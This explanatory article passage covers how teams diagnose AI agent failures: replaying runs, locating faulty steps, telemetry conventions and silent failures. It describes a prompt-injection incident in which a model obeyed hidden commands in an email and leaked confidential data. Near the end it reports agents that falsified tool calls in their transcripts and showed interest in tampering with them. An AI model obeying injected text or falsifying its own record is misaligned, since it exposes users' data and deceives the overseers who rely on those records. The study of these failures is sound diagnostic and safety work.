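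Public advisories established two factors in the incident. The harness neither detected the malicious text coming in nor stopped the confidential data going out, which is a system factor. The email in the inbox is a contextual factor. But the advisories didn't establish why the model followed the hidden commands. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's request, which is an error of understanding. Or its reasoning may have identified them as not part of the user's request, and it complied anyway, which is an error of decision-making.

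The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If the model couldn't tell whose instructions it was reading, Microsoft could mark outside text more clearly, but this would help much less if the model recognized the commands as foreign and followed them anyway. To decide between these explanations, Ezell and colleagues wanted the logs of the email and the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text, and the change log for Microsoft's defenses. (Reasoning text may not reliably reflect how a model reached its action.) Without those records, outsiders also couldn't judge whether the patch had removed the weakness or only blocked one email.

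### Why "fix the prompt" is often a poor finding

When a team can't tell which factor mattered, adding a sentence to the system prompt may not fix the problem. The model may not follow the sentence, and the sentence may address a symptom rather than the cause. The team will still be tempted to add it, because the prompt is the only part of the agent that anyone on the team can edit in a minute.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a fault that its researchers planted in an agent that pays suppliers. The agent loads an out-of-date instruction file that lets invoices below $50,000 skip the procurement department, although current policy sets the limit at $25,000. When a $45,000 invoice arrives, the agent routes it as an ordinary invoice, and later steps ignore a field marking it for procurement review. Somebody reading the trace would probably notice the ignored field first and add "always check the review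 field" to the prompt. But the next agent to load the file would still use the wrong limit.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team had a similar problem with its own research agent. Users complained that the agent missed information that was easy to find. The team couldn't tell whether the agent was writing poor search queries, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools. A better prompt might have helped with the queries or sources, but it wouldn't have fixed a broken tool. The team found the causes after adding tracing to the live system.

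Sometimes the prompt is at fault. In May 2025 somebody changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok so that it would give a specific answer on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Blaming the prompt was justified because a specific change to it matched the new behavior. "The prompt should have been clearer" is a weak finding because it is true of nearly every incident, and a team can't refute it by rerunning the agent once or twice.

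### Why the same request can produce different runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favors the most likely tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how this randomness spreads through an agent's run. Each step builds on the text of earlier steps, so one different token can lead the agent to run a different search, get a different result and issue a different refund.

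The randomness comes from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. If the seed, model, input and hardware calculations are all the same, the output will be too. Customers who rent a model from a provider seldom control all of these.

Outputs still vary in practice when the temperature is set to 0, even though the software then always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this mainly to the way servers process many customers' requests together in a batch. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The server's programs divide up their additions differently depending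 on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Other customers' traffic can therefore slightly change a request's token scores, and when two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores highest.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the relevant programs so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 responses were identical. The rewritten programs were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds, compared with 26 with the standard software.

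*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a system called LLM-42 that reduces this overhead by enforcing identical results only for the requests that need them. The extra work is roughly proportional to those requests' share of the traffic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shift between runs. The shift was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8, so an agent's close decisions are the most likely to change between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's accuracy on the same test at temperature 0 varied by more than ten percent between repeats.

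The world outside the model can also change between runs. An agent that repeats a search may get different results because the database or a web page has changed, or because a request has timed out. The model then receives different text, so the second run isn't a true repeat of the first.

An unannounced model update can also change an agent's failure rate. Random variation averages out over many runs, so a team can estimate a stable rate by running the agent more often. If the provider changes the model, the runs from before and after describe two different systems, and more runs won't help unless the team knows which version each run used. GPT-4o kept its name after the April 2025 update, so a deployer who recorded only the name couldn't have told from its own logs which runs used the updated model. Ezell and colleagues ask for the exact version for this reason.

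### Replaying a run

Replay means running an agent again from recorded inputs and tool results, so that a team can change one thing while keeping most of the other variation constant. The table below, adapted from a scheme by Hydari and Iqbal, shows what the team has to record and how far it can keep each source of variation constant.

| Source of variation | What to record | Can the team keep it fixed? |
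|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Every model output; temperature and seed | Yes, by playing back the recorded output |
| Batching and rounding | Model version and, on the team's own servers, software and hardware | Rarely on a rented model, except by playing back the output |
| Context | The full text sent to the model, memory contents, list of tools | Yes |
| Harness | Code version, retries, timeouts | Mostly |
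| Tools and outside world | Every tool result; a copy of the database at the start | Yes for recorded calls; new calls need a copy or a simulation |
| Model updates | Exact version identifier | Only while the provider still offers that version |

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace, a system that works this way. During the original run, SymTrace stores each request to the model or a tool and its reply, the order of events, and which events depended on which. It also stores the task, the starting state and the configuration.

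Suppose the shop's team wants to use one of the 46 wrong refunds to test its guess about the memory note. It picks the moment just before the agent searched the orders and restarts the harness. Before each model or tool call, SymTrace compares the new request with the recorded one. If they match, it returns the recorded reply, so no real refund or email goes out. Otherwise it stops, because the replay no longer follows the original run. At the chosen moment, the team deletes the note from the agent's context. From then on, the agent runs live against a copy of the orders database.

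One such replay proves little, because the agent might have chosen the right customer anyway. The team has to run both the altered and unaltered versions many times from the same point. In an invented example, it runs 100 replays of each combination of the two suspected factors.

| | New order of search results | Old order of search results |
|---|---|---|
| Note present | 5 wrong refunds | 0 wrong refunds |
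| Note deleted | 0 wrong refunds | 0 wrong refunds |

If deleting the note had left the true failure rate at 5 percent, 100 clean replays would happen only about 0.6 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), so the note very probably matters. The order of the results seems to matter just as much. Plausibly, the note makes the agent search by surname, and the new order then puts the wrong customer first. An engineer who had tested only the note or only the search tool would have called that one the root cause. Replays like these let a team measure Cook's point.

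Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want researchers to run a test before publishing claims about why an agent failed. Researchers would stop the run partway, change only the history that the agent sees, and let it continue. Most existing explanations come from a judge who reads a finished transcript and names the fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want researchers to measure how faithfully the replay restored the original state. They found no such measurement reported for any of the earlier methods they reviewed. Hidden details can spoil a replay that looks right. In one of their checks, all 24 cases matched the live run once they had restored the recorded position in a stream of random numbers.

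To measure how much replay helps, Luan and colleagues gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent systems and collected 536 failures. Even at temperature 0, running a failed task again reproduced the same failure only 68 percent of the time. Replaying it with SymTrace raised that to 81 percent. A replay can still turn out differently because the part of the run after the chosen point is live.

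Their results suggest that trial and error is an unreliable way to repair failures. Restarting the whole task repaired at most 6.9 percent of the failures within three attempts, whether the agents got no help, some feedback or advice from a separate critic. A single correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.2 percent. Some of those repairs may be luck, because an agent that continues live from that step can succeed without the correction.

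### How many clean runs are enough

Trusting a repair for the refund fault, which occurred in about 1 run in 20, required 59 clean runs, and a rarer fault requires many more. If a fault occurs in 1 run out of 200 and the repair does nothing, the probability that 100 runs will all be clean is still 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 percent.

To bring that chance below 5 percent, the team needs n clean runs, where 0.995ⁿ < 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6, so the team needs 598 clean runs. Dividing three by the failure rate gives an approximate answer, which is 600 here.

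A series of 598 clean runs is good evidence that the failure rate is now below 1 in 200, but it can't show that the rate is zero. A partial repair is much harder to detect. If a change halves the rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400, the team needs roughly 9,400 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, meaning each has the same 1-in-200 chance of failing whatever happened in the others. This is often false for agents. Runs that share a memory store can all fail after one of them writes a bad note. Runs in the same hour use the same version of the model, so 598 clean runs on Tuesday are weak evidence about a version deployed on Wednesday.

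A rare input breaks the assumption in a less obvious way. Suppose the fault occurs whenever, and only when, a customer has a hyphenated surname, and 1 customer in 200 has one. The calculation still holds if the team draws 598 fresh requests from live traffic. But the team is more likely to run a fixed set of, say, 100 test requests six times each. There is a 61 percent chance that none of the 100 contains a hyphenated surname. If none does, all 600 runs will be clean even if the repair does nothing, and repeating the same requests more times won't reveal the fault.

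In that situation the recorded failure is far more useful than extra runs. A single replay of a request from a customer called Smith-Jones shows whether the repair works on that request. Many faults probably need both a rare input and an unlucky random draw. If 1 request in 10 has the risky feature, and the agent mishandles 1 in 20 of those, the overall failure rate is again 1 in 200. Replaying a risky request raises the rate to 1 in 20, so the team needs only 59 clean runs to check the repair on that request, instead of 598. The team still has to try other risky requests, because the repair may work only on the one they replayed.

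Some repairs avoid most of this arithmetic. If the refund tool refuses any order that doesn't belong to the customer who is asking, the team can check that rule with a few ordinary tests of the tool, since the rule gives the same answer every time. The team doesn't have to measure how often the agent attempts such a refund. This is another reason to prefer a check in the code to a new sentence in the prompt.

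### Locating the faulty step

Replay can test a suspected step, but someone must first choose which step to test, and a trace may have more than a hundred. Researchers call the task of finding the step that caused a failure "failure attribution," and much of their work builds on two projects from 2025. One of them, MAST, catalogues the ways multi-agent systems fail. According to the summary in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), MAST lists 14 failure modes, based on more than 1,600 traces, and problems of coordination and system design do as much harm as mistakes by individual models.

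The other project is Who&When, a dataset that scores attempts to find the faulty step. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes its 184 logs of failed tasks, 126 from systems assembled by an algorithm and 58 from a hand-built system called Magentic-One. Three experts agreed on which agent and which step were to blame in each log. In the dataset's original tests, GPT-4o did the same task in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly deciding which half contained the error. Reading the whole log identified the right agent about 52 percent of the time. But none of the methods found the right step in more than 14 percent of the logs, and picking a step at random also scored 14 percent.

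Ge and colleagues' method, Famas, adapts a technique for finding bugs in ordinary programs. It runs the failed task another 20 times and looks for actions that appear often in the failed runs and rarely in the successful ones. Its basic score for an action is the average of the share of failed runs that contain that action and the share of runs with that action that were failures. Suppose 14 of the 21 runs, including the original, fail. A bad search that appears in 13 of the failures and 1 success scores 0.93, while a planning step that appears in all 21 runs scores 0.83. Famas then adjusts the scores for how often each agent acts and repeats itself. It took about 105 minutes per failure.

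*FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps to trace a bad result back to the step that produced it. The table gives the share of logs in which each method chose the right step.

| Method | 126 algorithm-generated logs | 58 hand-built logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, halving | 16.6% | 6.9% |
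| Famas | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |

The figures for Famas aren't strictly comparable with the rest because Famas groups similar actions and is scored on choosing the right group, whereas the other methods must identify the exact step. Its design also limits it to failures that recur. If a fault occurs in 1 run out of 200, there is a 90 percent chance that 20 reruns contain no failure, which leaves Famas with only the original failure to compare against the successes.

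FALAT does much better than the early attempts, but it still misses the exact step in more than half of the logs. It usually picks a step close to the right one, which may be enough for an engineer who can read the neighboring steps. Newer models might do better than either, although there is a problem with the reference answers they would be scored against.

Human labels for the faulty step are uncertain. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people mark the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.91 on customer-service tasks, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on programming tasks, which averaged 120. When several factors contribute to a failure, two experts can reasonably choose different steps.

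One way to know the cause of a failure is to plant the error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, was built by inserting one mistake into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that failed as a result. But planting a mistake can leave marks that give it away. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in the runs of one agent that plays text games, the recorded reasoning stopped after the planted error. A program could therefore find the error 99.7 percent of the time by picking the last step with any reasoning, without analyzing the failure.

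*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does not use the labels. Fairly small models worked as agents in a simulated online retailer with orders, refunds and stock records. A second model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the state just before that step and checked that every earlier result matched the recording exactly. They then let the original agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action, so it does not count recoveries that would have happened anyway.

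Canale and Soulis tried 13 recent models on 62 failures. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. There were 5 failures that no model repaired. Earlier work had found that naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time in existing tests, which check answers against human labels, so Canale and Soulis also made a strong model always change the last step. This lowered its score by 17.1 points in their test, where the change had to repair the run.

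These results are more encouraging than the older ones, but the question is narrower. A replacement action can rescue a run without showing why it went wrong, much as restoring the old connection limit ended the checkout outage before anyone had diagnosed it. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and say the score measures effective intervention. They also chose failures that repeat. An agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task, then succeed in at most one of five replays of its own action. The shop's refund fault, which appears in about one in twenty reruns, would not have qualified.

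## What agent telemetry records and which failures it misses

Every method of finding the cause of a failed run requires a recording of the run and somebody who knows that it failed. The shop had recordings of all 46 wrong refunds by Sunday night, but nobody opened them until a customer wrote in on Monday.

### Metrics, logs and traces

Telemetry is the data a running system emits about itself, and engineers usually divide it into metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number the system measures repeatedly, such as the share of checkouts that failed in the last two minutes. A log is a list of timestamped entries that each describe one event, such as a timeout. A trace connects the steps of a single request. Each step is a span, with a start time, an end time, a status and named attributes. In the checkout outage, the alert came from a metric, and the engineer found the wait for a database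 connection in a span.

Agents produce logs, metrics and traces. Wang and colleagues list the metrics that teams commonly add for agents, which cover the cost of model calls and the performance of searches in stored documents. The bigger change is in the traces. When one ordinary program calls another, the interface largely fixes what they exchange, so an engineer can tell a good deal from the span's name. An agent composes its arguments during the run, so a trace without them is of little use.

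This kind of telemetry works well for failures that produce an error. Wang and colleagues print a log from a multi-agent refund system in which one agent labels a field "reason" where the next step expects "refund_reason_code". The log shows a warning about the mismatch and, a third of a second later, a 400 error from the refund service. An engineer could find the fault quickly by searching the log for errors.

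### One wrong refund as a trace

The table below is an invented trace of one of the shop's 46 wrong refunds. Customer 4417, whose surname is Okafor, has complained about a broken kettle. Customer 9082 has the same surname.

| Span | Arguments or input | Result | Tokens in / out | Version or permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Message from customer 4417 | "Refund complete" | 9,840 / 235 | Agent version 2.3 |
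| Model call | System prompt, message, memory note | Request to search orders | 2,100 / 60 | Model version of 14 August |
| Search orders | Surname "Okafor" | Order 58213 (customer 9082), order 57760 (customer 4417) | – | May read every order |
| Model call | The same text plus the search results | Request to refund order 58213 | 2,480 / 45 | Model version of 14 August |
| Issue refund | Order 58213, $63 | Success | – | May refund any order |
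| Model call | The same text plus the refund result | Request to send an email | 2,560 / 110 | Model version of 14 August |
| Send email | To customer 4417: the money is on its way | Success | – | May email any customer |
| Model call | The same text plus the email result | "Refund complete" | 2,700 / 20 | Model version of 14 August |

All eight spans have a success status, the run took eleven seconds, and the tools did what the model requested. But the complaint came from customer 4417, and the refunded order belongs to customer 9082. Finding this mistake requires comparing two rows, so monitoring software that checks one span at a time will miss it.

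### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common names and formats for telemetry, so a team can combine records from different programs or change its monitoring product. Its conventions for generative AI cover most of the table. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for invoking an agent, with attributes for the agent's version, the conversation, the token counts, and settings such as temperature and seed. Separate attributes record the model that the deployer requested and the model that responded. The shop could use the second to detect that its provider had moved to a new version, but only if that version had a new name.

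The conventions have no attribute for permissions, so the shop would have to add its own to fill in the last column for the tools. This gap is significant because at PocketOS the reviewers mainly asked which credential the agent had used and what else that credential authorized.

A team that keeps the default settings also loses the second and third columns. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes tool arguments, tool results and message text "opt-in", so the recording software should leave them out unless the team asks for them. With the defaults, the shop's engineer would have seen a successful search, a successful refund and a successful email, but no surname or order number. She could read the surname in the traces only because somebody had turned the option on.

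The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in each of five successive releases. One release renamed the attribute for the provider, and later ones added an event for evaluation results, a span for searches of stored documents and a count of reasoning tokens. The old documentation page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, is now only a notice that the conventions have moved to their own repository. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the move happened in June 2026 and that, as of 21 August, the new repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release.

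To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry tells software that follows version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep using the old names unless the team opts in to the new ones. Two agents in the same company may therefore record the provider under different names, and an engineer who searches for one name will miss the other agent's runs. The conventions are still worth adopting, but a team should note which version each agent follows.

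### Recording from outside the harness

Most agent traces come from the harness, which records only the events its programmers chose to log. If a coding agent asks to run a project's tests and the test script deletes a folder, the harness logs one tool call, with the command and whatever the script printed. The deletion happens in another program, so it may not appear in the trace.

*AgentSight* (2025) presents a monitor that works at the boundary between the agent and the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Other programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, so the monitor can record these events without any change to the agent. It also captures the agent's exchanges with its model and works out which events followed from which exchange. In the example above, it could connect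 the model's request to the test script, and the script to the deleted folder.

Kernel records have little business meaning. For the refund agent, they would show connections to the orders database and the payment service, which look the same whether the refund is right or wrong. They also cover only the machine the agent runs on. At PocketOS, a monitor like AgentSight could have recorded the agent opening the file with the token and then contacting Railway, but not the deletion, which took place on Railway's servers. Recording from outside the agent is therefore most valuable for agents that run commands on a computer. It would also be harder for an agent to tamper with than a log kept by its own harness.

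### Fast, error-free and wrong

Better recording doesn't help if nobody knows which run to look at. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that manages medical appointments. A patient asks to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new time is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then can't find a free slot. Every tool call returns a success code because canceling an appointment is a valid action, and no status code covers the agent's actual mistake, which is the order of the steps.

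A failure is silent if every automatic indicator shows a healthy system while the failure lasts. Ordinary software can also fail silently, for example by charging the wrong rate of tax, but it usually makes the same mistake for every customer in the same position, so the mistake is easier to notice and reproduce. The refund agent got about one request in forty wrong, and the metrics did not distinguish those requests from the rest.

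Some researchers hope to detect such failures by combining many weak signals. In *ADE-PRF*, Liu (2026) imagines a model that returns valid output for a thousand calls, although the quality starts to fall at the five-hundredth. Liu's system combines 20 signals, from memory use to the consistency of the output, into a health score out of 100, and forecasts that score eight hours ahead. In a 15-day trial, one forecasting method came within ten points of the later score 99.65 percent of the time. This is evidence that the score is predictable, but it does not show that the score reflects how well the agent is working, and the trial included only two episodes of degradation. The same method predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8 percent of the time, but always predicting a fall would have done just as well, because the score fell in 76.8 percent of cases.

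A team that runs an open model on its own servers can also record signals from inside the model, as Wang and colleagues suggest. The token scores might show that searching by surname and searching by email address scored almost equally. This would help an engineer who already suspected the search, but the scores wouldn't reliably identify wrong refunds, because a model can give a high score to a wrong choice and a middling score to a right one.

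### Four substitutes for an error message

No error code indicates that an agent refunded the wrong person, so teams have to detect such failures in other ways. They can use another model to grade the runs, have staff read a sample, wait for users to complain, or check the effects of the agent's actions.

**Model graders** are the only one of these that can read every run and judge its meaning. Engineers at PagerDuty (2026), whose software alerts on-call staff, use them to monitor the company's own agents, because an agent that has gone wrong doesn't "turn a dashboard red". They warn that a grader's alert means only that something might be broken. In their example, an assistant's grades for choosing tools fell below a threshold. A second agent pulled the failing traces, read the grader's explanations, looked for recent code changes, and found a real but minor decline that didn't need urgent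 attention. A fall in the grades can also come from an outage in another service the agent depends on, and grades based on a small sample are noisy.

False alarms are a problem even for a good grader, because most runs are fine. Suppose the shop's grader flags 90 percent of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 5 percent of other runs. Over the weekend it would flag about 41 of the 46 bad runs and 93 of the 1,854 good ones, so about 70 percent of its flags would be false. The flags would still have been very useful, since a staff member could check all 134 runs in a morning. But the grader would need to see the search results, because with only the customer's message and the agent's reply it would have found nothing wrong with any of these runs.

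**Sampled human review** may catch problems that nobody thought to ask a grader about, if the reviewer is careful, but a person can read only a few runs. If the shop's staff had read 2 percent of the weekend's requests, or 38, their sample would have had a 61 percent chance of including at least one wrong refund. For a fault that affects 1 run in 200, the chance would have been only 17 percent. The reviewer would also have had to notice the mismatched customer numbers in a conversation that otherwise reads normally.

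**User reports** are free and concern harm that someone has felt, but they arrive late and depend on who notices. Most of the customers who were waiting for money kept waiting instead of reporting a problem, and the 46 strangers who received it had little reason to write in. Users are even less likely to report an answer that is wrong but believable, because they don't know that it is wrong.

**State checks** examine the result rather than the agent's messages. Every hour, the shop could list refunds for orders that didn't belong to the customer who had complained. This would have caught all 46, with no false alarms and very little computation. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and a team that has thought of it can often build it into the tool instead. State checks also miss harm along the way. If the appointments agent cancels the old slot and then happens to find a new one, the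 calendar looks right, even though the agent took a risk that the patient had ruled out. Many of the repaired runs in Wang and colleagues' experiment had the same problem.

The state check is the best of the four for the refund agent, because the shop can define a correct refund exactly. For an agent that writes reports or answers open questions, there may be no exact definition of a correct output, so the team has to rely on graders and readers.

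### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

It's hard to find out how well these methods work in a live system, because failures that nobody notices don't appear in any statistics. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of failures that somebody eventually noticed. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant based on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. About 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac collect notes, look for connections between them and send digests to Wu over messaging apps. By the end of the study, the assistant had 4,286 automatic tests of its code and 827 "governance checks", most of which verify that the system's configuration and behavior follow its rules.

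Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, 22 incidents had a silent phase and received a full postmortem. Wu sorts them by how the error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live machine behaved differently from the development machine | 1, plus 6 smaller events | An unusual character stopped a monitoring script for 7 days |
| The code relied on an assumption that was false in live use | 4 | A component couldn't find a file and ran without its filter for 5 days |
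| Some layer discarded the error or its cause | 5 | An alert gave only "502: Bad Gateway" when a free quota had run out |
| Misplaced text led to a confident false statement | 4 | A report on a crisis that didn't exist |
| Somebody skipped an operational step, or a diagnostic tool failed unnoticed | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

Wu gives the range of silences as 13 hours to 60 days, although one incident on the list, a complete outage in which three alarms failed, lasted only nine hours. The 13-hour case began when the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the surrounding software reserved. If the file had any content, the software prompted the model to answer with a short code meaning that nothing needed attention, and another component removed that code from outgoing messages. The user therefore got an empty reply to every message, even though each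 component worked as intended.

In the 60-day case, the Mac's privacy protection was blocking scheduled jobs from accessing the backup disk. It also blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate, and they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the real one in the operating system's log. A diagnostic tool that gives the same output when it finds nothing and when it is denied access is worse than no tool, because its output appears to settle the question.

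### How an error page became a news report

The false report came from a nightly job that looks for themes across about 290 notes. In the first stage, a model extracts the important points from the notes. One night, a malformed character in a note cut off a request to the model halfway through, and the server returned the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The job's logging function printed errors to the program's standard output. The next stage treated everything there as data, so it saved the error messages as if they were points from the notes.

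In the second stage, another model call had to find themes in the saved text. Given many error messages, the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was having no such crisis. The system sent the analysis out as a normal digest. The most important repair changed a single line so that the logging function printed errors to a separate channel that no later stage reads as data.

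Wu calls this behavior "fail-plausible". In an ordinary pipeline, misplaced error text usually causes a crash or obvious garbage. A language model can turn the same text into something that reads like a normal result, which removes the last clue that something failed. Wu presents the four incidents of this type as models converting bad context into false statements, but in one of them ordinary backup code produced the false content without a model, so perhaps only three belong to a new kind of failure.

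In nearly every postmortem, Wu distinguishes the trigger that set off the failure, the amplifier that spread it, and the concealer that hid it. Here the trigger was the malformed character, the amplifier was the logging function that mixed errors with data, and the concealer was roughly the lack of any check that the saved text came from the notes. Wu argues that repairing only the trigger is cosmetic, because odd characters will keep appearing, while a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers.

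The scheme fits the shop's refunds well. The memory note and the new order of search results were triggers, and the refund tool that accepted any order number was the amplifier. The concealer was the lack of any comparison between the person who complained and the person who got the money. A conventional list of contributing factors could easily leave out the concealer because it didn't cause any of the wrong refunds, even though it allowed the shop to send 46 of them instead of one. Wu recommends that every incident report include how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it, which would be a useful addition to the records investigators need.

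### Who noticed, and what the checks were worth

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70 percent of the silent failures, often because a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. The automatic tests found almost none, but this is little evidence about tests in general, because a failure that a test had caught in time would not have become a silent incident. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, without coding, and reports that this still finds more than the automatic checks do.

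Wu also has a model grade the previous day's output. The grader has found real problems, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs, one of which made it wrongly report that a text had been cut off. Like the other language-model components, a grader can fail silently.

Partway through the study, Wu audited the governance checks against the first 15 incidents. The checks that existed beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them and would have given a partial warning in 2. The study included only incidents in which the automatic indicators had stayed green, which makes this result less surprising. In 12 of the 15, the failure involved something that no check had ever covered, so running the existing checks more carefully wouldn't have helped.

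Wu judged that the checks added after 13 of the 15 incidents (87 percent) would block a repeat. That count includes partial protection of at least half, and it rests mostly on judgment rather than observed recurrence. Wu tested some of these judgments by deliberately breaking the system in 16 ways, ten of which replayed known incidents. The checks caught all 16, but only after Wu had added more checks in response to an earlier attempt. Deliberate breakage also exposed 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and reporting success each time. A team that adds a check after an incident should reproduce the fault once to see whether the check fires.

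The study has serious limits, most of which Wu states. It covers eight weeks of one system, and the same person designed, owns and runs that system and decided what counted as an incident. No independent annotators checked the classification. Anthropic's model Claude helped to build the system, co-wrote the postmortems and drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision. Failures that were still silent in June are missing, so some may have stayed silent for more than 60 days. The 70 percent figure is unlikely to hold at other companies, especially those where no employee reads most of what the agents produce. The postmortems and code are public, so others can check the counts. The risk of an error page becoming a news report doesn't depend on these statistics, because it exists in any system that feeds error text to a model as data.

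### What full recording costs

OpenTelemetry leaves message text out by default, even though recording everything is the safest policy if wrong runs look just like right ones. It gives three reasons: the text takes up a lot of storage, privacy rules may apply to it, and people with access to operational data aren't always allowed to see customers' data. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Recording the text directly in the trace is better suited to testing.

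If every model call is stored in full, storage grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, because each call repeats the text of the earlier ones. The refund run ended with about 2,700 tokens of context, but its four calls sent 9,840 in total. If each of n calls adds k new tokens, the calls send k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. A coding agent that makes 100 calls and adds 2,000 tokens each time ends with 200,000 tokens of context but sends 10.1 million, or about 40 megabytes of text. A team that stores each new piece of text once, with a list of which pieces went into each call, needs about a fiftieth of the space and loses no information. This works less well if the harness shortens or rewrites the earlier text.

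To save space, many teams keep the traces of all failed requests and a small share of the successful ones. This is sensible when failed requests have an error status, but the refund agent's 46 wrong runs all had a success status. A team that kept 5 percent of successful traces would have had about two of the 46 left on Monday.

Personal data is harder to deal with than storage. The search in the example returned the details of customer 9082, who had never contacted the shop, and the trace now contains them. Deleting all names and customer numbers would protect that customer, but it would also remove the evidence that the agent had confused two people. Replacing each name with a code is better, since a reviewer can still see that the complaint and the refund belonged to different customers. The team has to use the same code for each person throughout the run and watch for names in free text.

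Retention periods should depend on how long failures stay silent. In Wu's longest case, the failure stayed silent for 60 days, twice the default retention period that Ezell and colleagues reported for Anthropic in 2025, so a provider's copy of the records might not have covered the start of such an incident. Providers revise these periods and may set different ones for different products, so a deployer has to check its own contract for the current figure.

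Under a zero-retention contract, the provider stores nothing, so there are fewer places from which private text can leak. A hospital or bank may refuse to use the model without such a contract. But it also means that only the deployer can keep a record. If the deployer has also kept OpenTelemetry's default settings, nobody has the text, and a postmortem on the refunds would have to rely on tool names and call times.

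The shop could reasonably keep the full text for 90 days, with codes in place of names, in a store that only a few engineers can open. It could keep the span names, versions and token counts for a year, since they contain little personal data and take up little space. When a complaint comes in, somebody should immediately copy the text of the affected runs to the incident's file, because the 90 days will otherwise run out during the investigation.

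## How far an agent's own record can be trusted

Even a complete trace is useful only if it is accurate. In the checkout outage, nobody doubted the deployment log, because the checkout servers could not edit it. The engineer who chose 10 could also explain why it had looked safe. Conventional postmortems rely on independent logs and on witnesses who can give their reasons. An agent, however, may be able to alter the files and programs that its record depends on, and any reasons it gives come from the same model whose behavior is under review.

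### The record of actions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then studied how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers about 1,300 transcripts, each the recorded text of one run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, the agent had falsified some tool calls, so the transcript doesn't match what the machine did. Every case they found was a small test and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed a certain word appears to have printed a different one.

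At least 20 percent of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think the true share is higher, because the program that searched for such statements used a narrow interpretation of the question. Some earlier, looser estimates were around 50 percent, but they also counted other ways of tampering with the scoring.

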